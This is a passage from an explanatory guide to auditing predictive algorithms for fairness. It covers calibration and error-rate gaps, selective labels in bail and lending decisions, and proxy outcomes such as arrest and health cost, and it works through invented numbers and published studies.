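B now has the higher false positive rate, and amplification has gone from 7.5 points to −5, though nobody's behaviour has changed and the scores are still calibrated. An auditor who finds a gap can therefore check whether the tool has better information about one group than another. Collecting better data on B might reduce the tool's errors for that group without anyone having to treat people of equal risk differently.

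Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert are more optimistic about disagreements between models. If two models disagree substantially about many people, those people's outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong. Suppose one model gives 1,000 defendants an average risk of 30%, another gives the same people 60%, and 450 of them reoffend. Raising the first model's scores for this group and lowering the second's would make both more accurate. Repeating this process brings the models closer together. However, the process requires outcomes, can't settle a disagreement about a handful of people, and doesn't prove that either model has found anyone's true risk.

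### Finding out where a gap comes from

An auditor with outcomes from earlier cases can investigate why a model's performance differs between groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyse this question with causal diagrams, which show what influences what in the data, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They find that even a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will generally perform unequally across groups, and that collecting more data won't change that.

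How a model's calibration and error rates compare across groups depends on how the groups differ. If people with the same features have the same risk in both groups, but some features are more common in one group, the best model that ignores group membership is equally well calibrated for both. Its error rates, however, generally differ between them. For example, smoking might raise the risk of a disease equally in both groups, while one group smokes more.

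In another situation, the disease is more common in one group, but sick patients have the same symptoms in both groups, and so do healthy patients. A model that ignores group membership then has equal error rates but generally isn't calibrated for each group. A patient with a cough is more likely to be sick in the group where the disease is more common, but the model predicts the same risk in both groups. Adding group membership as an input would fix the calibration but make the error rates unequal. A model can therefore do badly on one of the two measures because of what causes the difference between the groups and whether the model uses group membership, rather than because it was built carelessly.

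| How the groups differ | Best model without group membership | Best model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Some features are more common in one group | calibration equal, error rates generally unequal | the same |
| The outcome is more common in one group, but looks the same | error rates equal, calibration generally unequal | calibration equal, error rates generally unequal |
| The same features mean different risks, or the same outcome looks different | both generally unequal | calibration equal, error rates generally unequal |

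Pfohl and colleagues test an explanation by reweighting the whole population to match one group in some respect and comparing performance again. In the example with true risks, we can reweight group A directly to match B, with a quarter of the group at 60% risk and three quarters at 20%. Group A's false positive rate is then (0.25 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8), or 14%, the same as B's, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap.

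The researchers also tried the method on US census data. When a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, features from the census form explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. When it predicted enrolment in public health insurance, those features generally didn't explain the difference. Telling the model a person's group improved its predictions for nearly every group, so an auditor would have been wrong to assume that the features were enough.

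A gap between groups can be explained and still be unfair. A very poor model that ignores group membership can pass the test if people with the same features have the same risk, because it makes the same mistakes about similar people in both groups. The method also assumes that the data represent the people the model will serve, that the recorded outcomes are accurate, and that accurate prediction serves the goal of fairness. Records of arrests among released defendants violate at least the first two assumptions.

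### Before the outcomes arrive

The auditor of a new forecasting tool can estimate its error rates before any outcomes arrive by using the scores in place of the missing labels, as in an audit with few labels. A score of 60% counts as a 40% chance of not reoffending, so the expected false positive rate is

sum of (1 − score) for flagged people / sum of (1 − score) for everyone

In group A, this is (50 × 0.4) / (50 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.8), or 33%, and in B it is 14%. The auditor can warn the court about the 19-point gap before the tool affects anyone. COMPAS scores aren't probabilities, so an auditor would first have to convert each score into the rearrest rate of earlier defendants who received it.

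This estimate assumes that the tool is calibrated, but the auditor can later compare it with actual outcomes. Suppose that after two years only 25 of the 50 flagged people in A have reoffended, instead of the expected 30, while 10 of the other 50 have, as expected. The false positive rate is then 25 out of 65, or 38%. Of this, 33 points come from the mix of risks that the tool reported and 5 from overestimating the risk of people in A. With only 65 people, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the auditor would need several hundred more cases before attributing the difference to the tool.

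## When a decision hides the outcome

Bail decisions produce selective labels just as loan decisions do. A court can observe whether a defendant commits pretrial misconduct only if a judge releases that defendant. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* lists medical testing, hiring, child protection and tax audits as further examples. Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem, because people with missing outcomes usually differ from the others in ways that led someone to detain or refuse them.

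### Unseen outcomes and outcomes that never happen

When a doctor decides not to test a patient for an infection, the patient still either has it or doesn't, and a prompt test could reveal which. A detained defendant, however, has no chance to miss a court date, so there is no outcome to observe.

An auditor can estimate how many untested patients are infected by testing a random sample of them. To learn how detained defendants would behave if released, the auditor needs a court to release a few of them, or has to infer it from other people's behaviour. The calculations below assume that each detained person either would or would not have committed misconduct if released.

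### Why released people are a poor guide

Suppose a judge decides whether to release each defendant in two groups of 1,000. The counts are invented. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime, and a defendant "would comply" if they would commit no misconduct when released.

| Group | Released | Released, misconduct | Released, complied | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
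| A | 800 | 160 | 640 | 200 |
| B | 600 | 150 | 450 | 400 |

The judge detains twice as many people in B. To find out whether this is unfair, an auditor might ask how often the judge detains people who would comply:

wrongful detention rate = detained people who would comply / all people who would comply

This is the false positive rate of the judge's decisions. It cannot be estimated from data on released people alone, just as a lender's true positive rate cannot be estimated from data on approved applicants alone.

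Auditing a new risk tool only on released people can give a badly wrong false positive rate. Suppose 140 of the detained people in A and 270 in B would comply if released. In both groups, the tool flags 10% of the released people who complied and 60% of the detained people who would comply, because it uses many of the same records as the judge. An audit of released people finds a false positive rate of 10% in each group. Among everyone who would comply, the tool flags 148 of 780 in A (19%) and 207 of 720 in B (29%). The audit misses this 10-point gap because the judge detained more people in B who would comply.

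### The range without assumptions

An auditor who knows nothing about the detained people can still calculate the lowest and highest possible average risk for each group. If none of the 200 detained people in A would commit misconduct, the average risk is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%. If all of them would, it is 36%. In B, the range is 15% to 55%.

The wrongful detention rate in A is zero if nobody in detention would comply, and 200 / (640 + 200), or 24%, if all of them would. In B, it lies between zero and 400 / (450 + 400), or 47%. The ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell which group the judge treats worse, and more cases with the same proportions wouldn't narrow the ranges.

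The range can be much narrower when the auditor wants to know how a tool would perform in the judge's place. As D'Amour explains, the only uncertain cases are people whom the tool would release and the judge detained. Suppose the tool would release 650 people in B, and the judge released 550 of them, of whom 130 committed misconduct. The tool's releases would then include between 130 and 230 people who commit misconduct. If the tool would release only people whom the judge also released, the number would be known exactly.

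To calculate the wrongful detention rates for the judge's own decisions, we would need only one more number per group, the average risk. If it were 22% in A and 28% in B, 780 people in A and 720 in B would comply. The judge released 640 of them in A and 450 in B, and detained the other 140 and 270. The wrongful detention rates would then be 140 / 780, or about 18%, in A and 270 / 720, or 37.5%, in B.

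### Learning from more lenient judges

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimate this average risk by comparing judges. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge sees similar defendants. For a judge who released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would then be close to the average risk of the whole group. Real judges detain more people than that, so the researchers measure how the misconduct rate varies between stricter and more lenient judges, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

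In the invented court, suppose a more lenient judge also decides on 1,000 comparable defendants in each group.

| Group | Judge | Released | Misconduct among released | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | original | 800 | 160 | 20.0% |
| A | lenient | 950 | 204 | 21.5% |
| B | original | 600 | 150 | 25.0% |
| B | lenient | 900 | 245 | 27.2% |

In A, the misconduct rate rises by 1.5 points while the release rate rises by 15 points. Raising the release rate another 5 points would bring the misconduct rate to 22%. The same calculation gives 28% for B. These are the average risks the auditor needed.

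Random assignment helps even if the auditor doesn't trust the trend. The lenient judge left only 100 people in B with unknown outcomes, so average risk must be between 24.5% and 34.5% in B, and it must be between 20.4% and 25.4% in A. The original judge's wrongful detention rate is then between 14% and 20% in A and between 31% and 40% in B. Apart from sampling error, the auditor can conclude that, among people who would comply, this judge detains a larger share in B than in A. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* includes ranges of this kind, which come from earlier work by the economist Charles Manski.

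### Why auditing an algorithm takes four quantities

For a judge's own decisions, the auditor can count the released people who committed misconduct, so the only missing information is the average risk in each group. An algorithm may recommend releasing people whom the judge detained, so the auditor also needs the share of each group that the algorithm would release and that would commit misconduct.

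Let *t* be the share of a group that the algorithm recommends releasing, *m* the group's average risk, and *q* this extra share. Then

recommended for release, among people who would comply = (*t* − *q*) / (1 − *m*)

recommended for release, among people who would commit misconduct = *q* / *m*

The auditor can compute *t* without labels. With two groups, that leaves four quantities to estimate, *m* and *q* for each. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimate *q* in the same way as *m*. For each judge, they calculate the share of released defendants who both committed misconduct and would also be released by the algorithm. They then extend the trend across judges to a judge who releases everyone.

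Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 75% of A and 65% of B, and *q* is 13% in A and 14% in B.

| Recommended for release | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 75.0% | 65.0% | 10.0 points |
| People who would comply | 79.5% | 70.8% | 8.7 points |
| People who would commit misconduct | 59.1% | 50.0% | 9.1 points |

Arnold and colleagues combine the last two gaps, weighting each by the share of all defendants it applies to. Average risk across both groups is 25%, so the result is 0.75 × 8.7 + 0.25 × 9.1, or 8.8 points. On this measure, 8.8 of the 10 points remain after comparing people with the same misconduct potential (what they would do if released).

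### What the New York data showed

The researchers used 595,186 cases that came before 268 New York City judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges worked shifts set by a rotating calendar, so defendants who arrived at the same court at about the same time had no say in who heard their case. The judges released 73% of defendants.

Among released defendants, the misconduct rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. After extending the trends, the researchers estimated an average risk of 43.6% for Black defendants and 34.6% for white defendants, a difference of 9 points.

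The researchers trained their own algorithm on released defendants, using current charges and criminal history but not race, and set its threshold so that it also recommended releasing 73%. It recommended release for White defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among people with the same misconduct potential, the difference was 7.9 points, or 76% of the total. The abstract of the earlier working paper gives these figures as 8 points and 77%.

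The 2022 study found a smaller gap for the judges themselves. Their release rates differed by 6.8 points between the groups, and 4.2 points of that gap (62%) remained among people with the same misconduct potential. On this measure, an algorithm that never saw anyone's race treated the groups more unequally than the judges did. Also adjusting for differences in charges and criminal history reduced the 4.2 points by 0.7. This adjustment hides some of the judges' gap, because the disparity can arise through those differences.

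Most of the algorithm's 7.9-point gap between white and Black defendants came from people who would commit misconduct. The published estimates imply that, in this group, it recommended releasing about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among people who would comply, the figures were about 85% and 83%, a difference the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The result is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm would wrongly detain Black defendants more often, but much stronger evidence that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, it would wrongly release white defendants more often.

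Using only released defendants would have given a gap 1.2 points lower. Selective labels made little difference here, but an auditor couldn't have known this without estimating the hidden outcomes. Correcting for selective labels also improved the predictions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, found that a conventional algorithm's risk scores were 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. They adjusted each input, such as earlier convictions, to remove the racial difference that remained among people with the same potential. The new algorithm had no such gap, and its average squared error was 12.1% lower. However, the adjustment uses race explicitly, which could be illegal.

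### Assumptions and objections

The method depends on random assignment, and the researchers found no sign that lenient judges received systematically different defendants. It also requires that a judge affects misconduct only by deciding whether to release someone. If lenient judges also set conditions that make people more likely to return to court, for example, comparing judges would mix the effect of release with the effect of those conditions. Unlike many other studies of judges, the method doesn't have to assume that judges agree about who is risky, so it still works if a strict judge releases some people whom a lenient judge would detain.

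The trend is harder to check because it concerns people whom even lenient judges detain. In the longer working paper of the same title, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) tried a straight line, a curve and a flexible local fit. The algorithm's gap was 8.6, 8.0 and 7.9 points respectively, so the choice made little difference. All three could still be wrong if risk rises sharply among the last few people. In the invented court, the trend implies that 35 of the 100 people in B whom the lenient judge detained would commit misconduct. If the true number were 80, the original judge's wrongful detention rate would be 33% instead of 37.5%. The error is limited because so few outcomes remain hidden, and it could be far larger if the most lenient judge had released only 60%.

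A deeper objection is that the method compares defendants who would behave the same way if released. Judges don't know what a defendant will do, so they can only treat people with the same apparent risk alike. In the earlier example with true risks of 20% and 60%, the tool scored everyone correctly and used one threshold, yet it flagged 50% of one group and 25% of the other. Arnold and colleagues' measure would count about 21 of those 25 points, or 85%, as discrimination. So the 76% figure doesn't prove that the New York algorithm treated equally risky people differently.

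Arnold and colleagues accept that their measure includes disparities that come from accurate predictions, but they defend it with the American legal doctrine of disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with job performance. The researchers argue that misconduct plays the role in bail decisions that job performance plays in employment, so the right comparison is between people who would behave the same way. They add that showing such a gap would probably be necessary to win a case but might not be sufficient. Someone who thinks fairness means treating equal risks equally should use the estimated average risks but not call the whole 76% "discrimination".

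### Adjusting for recorded features

Most lenders and hospitals don't assign cases at random, but they do keep records. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) train a model on people with known outcomes and use it to predict the missing outcomes. This assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is known doesn't depend on what the outcome is. It also assumes that every kind of person had some chance of release or approval.

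In the invented court, the records might show whether each defendant had an earlier arrest.

| Group | Earlier arrest | Released | Misconduct rate among released | Detained | Expected misconduct among detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 600 | 17% | 100 | 17 |
| A | yes | 200 | 29% | 100 | 29 |
| B | no | 400 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| B | yes | 200 | 35% | 300 | 105 |

The auditor would expect 46 of the 200 detained people in A and 125 of the 400 in B to commit misconduct. The estimated wrongful detention rates are therefore 154 / 794, or 19%, and 275 / 725, or 38%. These are close to the correct 18% and 37.5% only because the records capture most of what the judge knew. If the judge had detained people mainly for threats they made in court, those people would be much riskier than the auditor would estimate from their records, and both estimated rates would be too high.

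Coston and colleagues tested the approach on 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which 44.9% led to a loan. They compared applicants from disadvantaged areas with the rest. For every method they tried, using only the funded applicants understated the gap in average predicted risk. An auditor can easily avoid this mistake, because predictions can be averaged over everyone who applied without knowing their outcomes. The test is weaker evidence of how well the approach handles hidden outcomes, because the researchers had to simulate the missing defaults. They did so from recorded features alone, which made the main assumption true.

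### Allowing for what the records leave out

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* lets the auditor assume a limit on how much unrecorded information matters, for example that detained people are between 1 and 1.5 times as likely to commit misconduct as released people with the same records. Setting both limits to 1 gives the same result as adjusting for recorded features, and removing the limits gives the range without assumptions.

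With limits of 1 and 1.5, between 46 and 69 of the detained people in A and between 125 and 188 of those in B would commit misconduct. The wrongful detention rate is 17% to 19% in A and 32% to 38% in B. The auditor can raise the upper limit until the two ranges meet, at about 2.3. So the judge treats B worse unless detained people in B are at least about 2.3 times as likely to commit misconduct as released people with the same records. A court official may find it easier to judge whether 2.3 is plausible than whether the records contain everything important.

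The paper's three authors, two of whom also worked on the 2021 study, applied this to a credit score at a large Australian bank. Among funded applications, the score's average squared error was 24% higher for people below the median income (0.169) than for those above it (0.136). The difference could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default within five months as funded ones with the same recorded features.

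The two groups barely differed on another measure. The score ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter about 62% of the time in the lower-income group and 60% in the higher-income group. With an upper limit of 1.25, the ranges for the two groups overlapped almost completely. Squared error also depends on how common defaults are, so the auditor has to decide which measure matters before asking how robust the finding is.

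Other data can help set the limits. For example, a lender can often see whether a refused applicant defaulted on another company's credit card. This helps only if card defaults predict loan defaults as well for refused applicants as for approved ones.

### Finding an algorithm that is better whatever the hidden outcomes

Sometimes an organization needs to decide whether to replace an algorithm, which can be easier than determining how unfair it is. The choice also matters under American employment law, because a practice with a disparate impact is illegal if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect.

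*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, an October 2026 draft, offers a test of whether an algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier, meaning that no alternative improves its accuracy for one group, or its fairness, without making something else worse. The authors measure accuracy by the share of wrong predictions and unfairness by the gap in selection rates. They fill in each missing label with the current algorithm's prediction. This makes the current algorithm look as accurate as possible, so an alternative that still improves on it would do so whatever the hidden outcomes were.

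Suppose the current algorithm predicts misconduct for 100 people of a certain kind. Judges released 70 of them, of whom 10 committed misconduct, and detained the other 30. An alternative predicts that all 100 would comply. If all 30 detained people would commit misconduct, the current algorithm is wrong about 60 people and the alternative about 40. Any other assumption about the 30 favours the alternative even more. If judges had released only 40 people, with 10 committing misconduct, and all 60 detained people would commit misconduct, the current algorithm would be wrong about 30 people and the alternative about 70, so the auditor couldn't be sure that the alternative was better.

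When a current yes/no algorithm fails the test, the paper shows how to construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap in selection rates, whatever the hidden outcomes are. The method requires known outcomes of both kinds among every kind of person. It doesn't cover gaps in error rates and hasn't yet been applied to real data.

Coston and colleagues also compared COMPAS with simple models that used only age and the number of earlier offences and whose error was within about 1% of COMPAS's. On a 100-point scale, the gap in average predictions between Black and white defendants ranged from −6 to 12 points for these models, compared with 19.4 for COMPAS. A less unequal tool of similar accuracy therefore seems possible. But the comparison covers only released defendants, because the data contained nobody who had stayed in jail.

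### Random checks and trials

An institution that can choose some cases at random doesn't have to guess about hidden outcomes. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, usually audits tax returns that look suspicious, so it learns little about the others. But it also audits randomly selected returns through its National Research Program. These audits reveal outcomes that already exist, since a return is accurate or inaccurate whether or not anyone audits it. A fairness auditor can use the results to estimate how often people in each group who paid the right tax still face an ordinary audit.

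To observe outcomes that its decisions would otherwise prevent, an institution has to change some of those decisions. Suppose the court randomly releases a tenth of the people whom the judge would have detained, and 6 of the 20 released in A and 13 of the 40 released in B commit misconduct. Allowing for sampling error, the wrongful detention rate is roughly 13% to 22% in A and 32% to 42% in B. These 60 releases are enough to show that the judge treats B worse, but 19 of the people released commit misconduct. Many courts would refuse to randomly release people charged with serious violence, in which case the result wouldn't apply to those people. Randomly detaining people whom a judge would release would be much harder to justify.

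A trial can also answer some questions without releasing people at random. D'Amour explains work on bail decisions by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who consider trials in which chance determines whether a judge sees an algorithm's advice. Suppose that, out of 1,000 defendants in B, judges without advice release 450 who comply, and that judges with advice release 490 who comply out of another 1,000. Both sets of defendants should include about the same number of people who would comply, so the advice prevents about 40 wrongful detentions per 1,000 defendants. The auditor doesn't need to know how many would comply in total. This works only if people behave the same way after release whether or not the judge had advice.

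Valdrighi and colleagues studied how a lender could keep learning about the people it tends to refuse. In their simulation, each applicant had a credit score from 1 to 10, which rose after repayment and fell after default. Four standard learning algorithms, three of them designed to respect constraints such as fairness, produced gaps of 30 to 41 points in true positive rates. The algorithms learned only from accepted applicants, among whom this gap is always zero, so their training data contained no gap to correct.

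The researchers' own algorithm predicts the missing outcomes and avoids policies that make accepted and refused applicants too different. It therefore approves some riskier people, which gives it better information for predicting the outcomes of applicants it refuses. The gap fell to 3 points, but the lender's total reward was about 23% lower than with the standard algorithms. Real borrowers could also end up with debts they can't repay, and the researchers acknowledge that learning by trial and error may be unacceptable when the stakes are high.

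### Choosing a method

The table applies each method to the original judge's decisions in the invented court.

| Method | What the auditor has to accept | Wrongful detention in A | Wrongful detention in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range without assumptions | nothing about hidden outcomes | 0–24% | 0–47% |
| Range from a lenient judge | random assignment | 14–20% | 31–40% |
| Trend across judges | random assignment and a trend that continues | 18% | 37.5% |
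| Recorded features | no important unrecorded information | 19% | 38% |
| Limits on unrecorded factors | detained people are 1 to 1.5 times as risky as their records suggest | 17–19% | 32–38% |
| Random release of a tenth | a truly random choice | 13–22% | 32–42% |

The auditor should start by calculating each group's range without assumptions, which takes a few minutes. If the ranges don't overlap, they show the direction of the gap. If they overlap and the hidden outcomes exist, as with untested patients or unaudited tax returns, checking a random sample is usually worth the cost. If they overlap but the hidden outcomes don't exist, random releases or approvals are the most reliable option, provided the institution can limit them to decisions where a mistake does little harm.

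Without random checks, the auditor should find out how cases are assigned to decision-makers. If a rota or a queue assigns them, comparing decision-makers is better than relying on records. The auditor should first report the range based on the most lenient decision-maker's cases. The trend across decision-makers is trustworthy only if some of them release or approve nearly everyone. If the assignment isn't random at all, the auditor can adjust for recorded features, but should also report how much riskier the people with hidden outcomes would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

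An auditor can also check one method against the other. Adjusting for recorded features gave an average risk of 27.5% in B, which lies inside the lenient judge's range of 24.5% to 34.5%. If it had given 20%, which is outside that range, the auditor would know that the records leave out something important about the detained people, provided that assignment was random and there were enough cases to rule out chance.

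## When the recorded outcome stands in for another

When a judge detains defendants, their cases have no label, so an auditor can see which outcomes are missing. But if the data uses a proxy label, such as arrest in place of offending, every case has a recorded outcome and nothing seems to be missing.

### A perfect score against the wrong record

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 300 in each group commit an offence. The police record 80% of the offenders in group A (240 people) but only 50% of those in group B (150 people). Nobody gets a record without offending. A model flags exactly the people who have a record.

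| | A, against the record | B, against the record | A, against offending | B, against offending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 24% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outcome true among people not flagged | 0% | 0% | 8% | 18% |

Measured against the recorded outcomes, the model makes no errors, is perfectly calibrated and has zero amplification. But it misses 60 people in A and 150 in B who did offend. The groups offend equally often, so the whole 9-point gap in selection rates comes from the police. If we treat A as the group with the higher reference rate, amplification relative to offending is 4.5 points.

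The gap in selection rates is the only warning sign, and an auditor who trusts the record will conclude that the gap exists because people in A offend more. A better model wouldn't help, because this one already predicts the record perfectly.

### Health costs and health needs

The health care system that predicted cost instead of medical need had the same fault. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could show this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* because they had a second measure of the outcome. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. Patients who scored in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme of extra help for people with complex health needs.

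The researchers compared the scores with patients' later costs and medical records. The algorithm was well calibrated for costs. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the score that qualified people for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate Black patients' needs.

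The count of illnesses also records only what doctors have diagnosed. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may miss more of their illnesses, which would mean the real gap is larger than the measured one. Blood pressure and blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

To find out how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

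| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also captured almost as much of the avoidable costs, which the programme is most likely to reduce, as predicting total costs did. The paper's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients based on their actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance.

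The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of cost and health, without changing the rest of the model, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Arrest and offending

Courts have no direct test for offending, but police reports often describe offenders who have not been arrested. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) used about 3.5 million police reports of violent crimes from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each crime had one offender and one victim, each of whom was either Black or white.

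In these data, the police arrested 56% of white offenders and 42% of Black offenders, although one might expect the higher rate for Black offenders.

| Crime | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
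| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |

Much of the gap reflects where the crimes took place. For simple assault, the police made arrests in 26% of cases in Memphis and 54% in Nashville. Within each city, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But 89% of the offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57% in Nashville, so combining the two cities produces a 15-point gap. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

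Small racial gaps within cities don't make arrest a good proxy. A tool trained on arrests from both cities would tend to underestimate offending in Memphis, where most offenders are Black. It would also underestimate the risk from people likely to commit rape, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

The study covers only crimes that the police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported about two in five violent crimes. It also leaves out drug offences, where the gap seems to go the other way. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for doing so. A tool that predicts arrest for any crime therefore mixes errors that run in opposite directions.

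Giving the tool more information can make its predictions of offending worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again. But a model that includes neighbourhood will predict a higher chance of arrest for them. Including it therefore improves predictions of arrest and worsens predictions of offending, so developers who choose inputs by how well they predict arrests will wrongly include it.

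### How much recording error would reverse a conclusion

Usually nobody knows how many offenders the record misses. An auditor can still find out how many it would have to miss to change a conclusion, using the sensitivity analysis that Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova developed. The auditor assumes a number of hidden offenders in each group, meaning people who offended but have no record, and recalculates the measure. The auditor then changes the assumed numbers until the conclusion reverses. For each group,

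true positive rate for offending = (flagged people with a record + flagged hidden offenders) / (people with a record + all hidden offenders)

In the example, the model flags nobody without a record, so the true positive rate is the share of offenders whom the police record. The auditor sees 240 records in A and 150 in B. If the police record 80% of offenders in A, 30% of A offend and the model's true positive rate there is 80%. The results for B depend on what the auditor assumes about the police.

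| Assumed share of B's offenders with a record | Share of B who offend | True positive rate in B | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18.8% | 80% | 0 points |
| 70% | 21.4% | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 25.0% | 60% | 20 points |
| 50% | 30.0% | 50% | 30 points |
| 40% | 37.5% | 40% | 40 points |

If the recording rates differ at all, it is no longer true that the model finds offenders equally well in both groups. But the claim that people in A offend more still holds as long as the police are more than 62.5% as likely to record an offender in B as in A. The auditor can calculate this threshold without knowing either recording rate, by dividing the share of people with a recorded offence in B (15%) by the share in A (24%).

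When a model makes errors against the record, as most do, the result also depends on how many hidden offenders it flags. Suppose another model flags 180 of the 240 people with a record in A (75%) and 90 of the 150 in B (60%), plus 100 people without a record in each group. It seems to miss a larger share of offenders in B. If A's record is complete, closing the gap would take at least 90 hidden offenders in B, and the model would have to flag all 90, since (90 + 90) / (150 + 90) is 75%, which would be a strange coincidence. But if A has 60 hidden offenders and the model flags none of them, its true positive rate in A falls to 180 / 300, or 60%, and the gap disappears without any hidden offenders in B. The auditor should therefore vary the assumptions for both groups.

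These are extreme cases. If the police miss flagged and unflagged offenders equally often, the true positive rate for offending is the same as for arrest, however many offenders they miss. The rate for offending is higher only if the model flags offenders the police miss more often than those they arrest, which Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova consider unlikely.

Their results show that a small error in recorded outcomes can change whether a tool is calibrated. COMPAS passed a test of calibration by race, but it would have failed when tested on actual reoffending if just 20 more white defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended without being arrested. A tool they built from Pennsylvania sentencing data overestimated white people's risk of rearrest, but it could have been calibrated for reoffending if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and the record for Black people was complete.

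Both results assume that white offenders are more likely to escape arrest. This is plausible for drug offences, but the later study of police reports suggests that they are less likely to escape arrest for robbery and assault. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduces the bounds by computer, warns that a sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security.

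### Proxies in systems now in use

Poor proxies are still common in public services. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes a fraud model at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that used any inaccuracy in a benefit claim as a proxy for fraud, so the label included honest mistakes even though fraud requires intent. Investigators later found that the model's errors varied with characteristics such as age and disability. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) blames the people who chose rearrest as the target, not the algorithm that predicts it.

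Coston proposes a test for developers who can't observe the outcome they care about. The developers name something the model shouldn't predict, such as race, and check whether the model predicts acceptable proxies for the outcome better than it predicts race. In a test on university admissions, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, and even a model that passes may rely on an unsound proxy. The model in the example would pass easily because it predicts the police record perfectly and group membership poorly, yet it misses half of B's offenders.

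An agency's own files show which families it dealt with, which may not be the families where children were most at risk, so evidence from outside the files is more informative. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a tool for child protection workers, measured children's health instead. It found that the tool reduced harm most for disadvantaged groups. In most comparisons, the results ruled out a widening of health gaps by ethnicity, gender or socioeconomic status, but the estimates for Black children were less precise.

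### How to check a proxy

The auditor should first state the intended outcome without referring to the data, for example "patients who will be seriously ill next year" rather than "patients with high predicted costs". *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends that developers do this before deployment, by asking what the target measures and for whom. Ordinary accuracy checks aren't enough. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed them as a label, because hospitals measure it reliably and models predict it well.

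Next, the auditor needs a second measure whose errors have a different source. Convictions can't be used to check arrests, because they usually depend on an arrest. Victim surveys and confidential surveys of offending are better. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues mention a study that compared speeding tickets with drivers' speeds, estimated from the movement of mobile phones. The second measure doesn't have to cover everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify cost as the biased label using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

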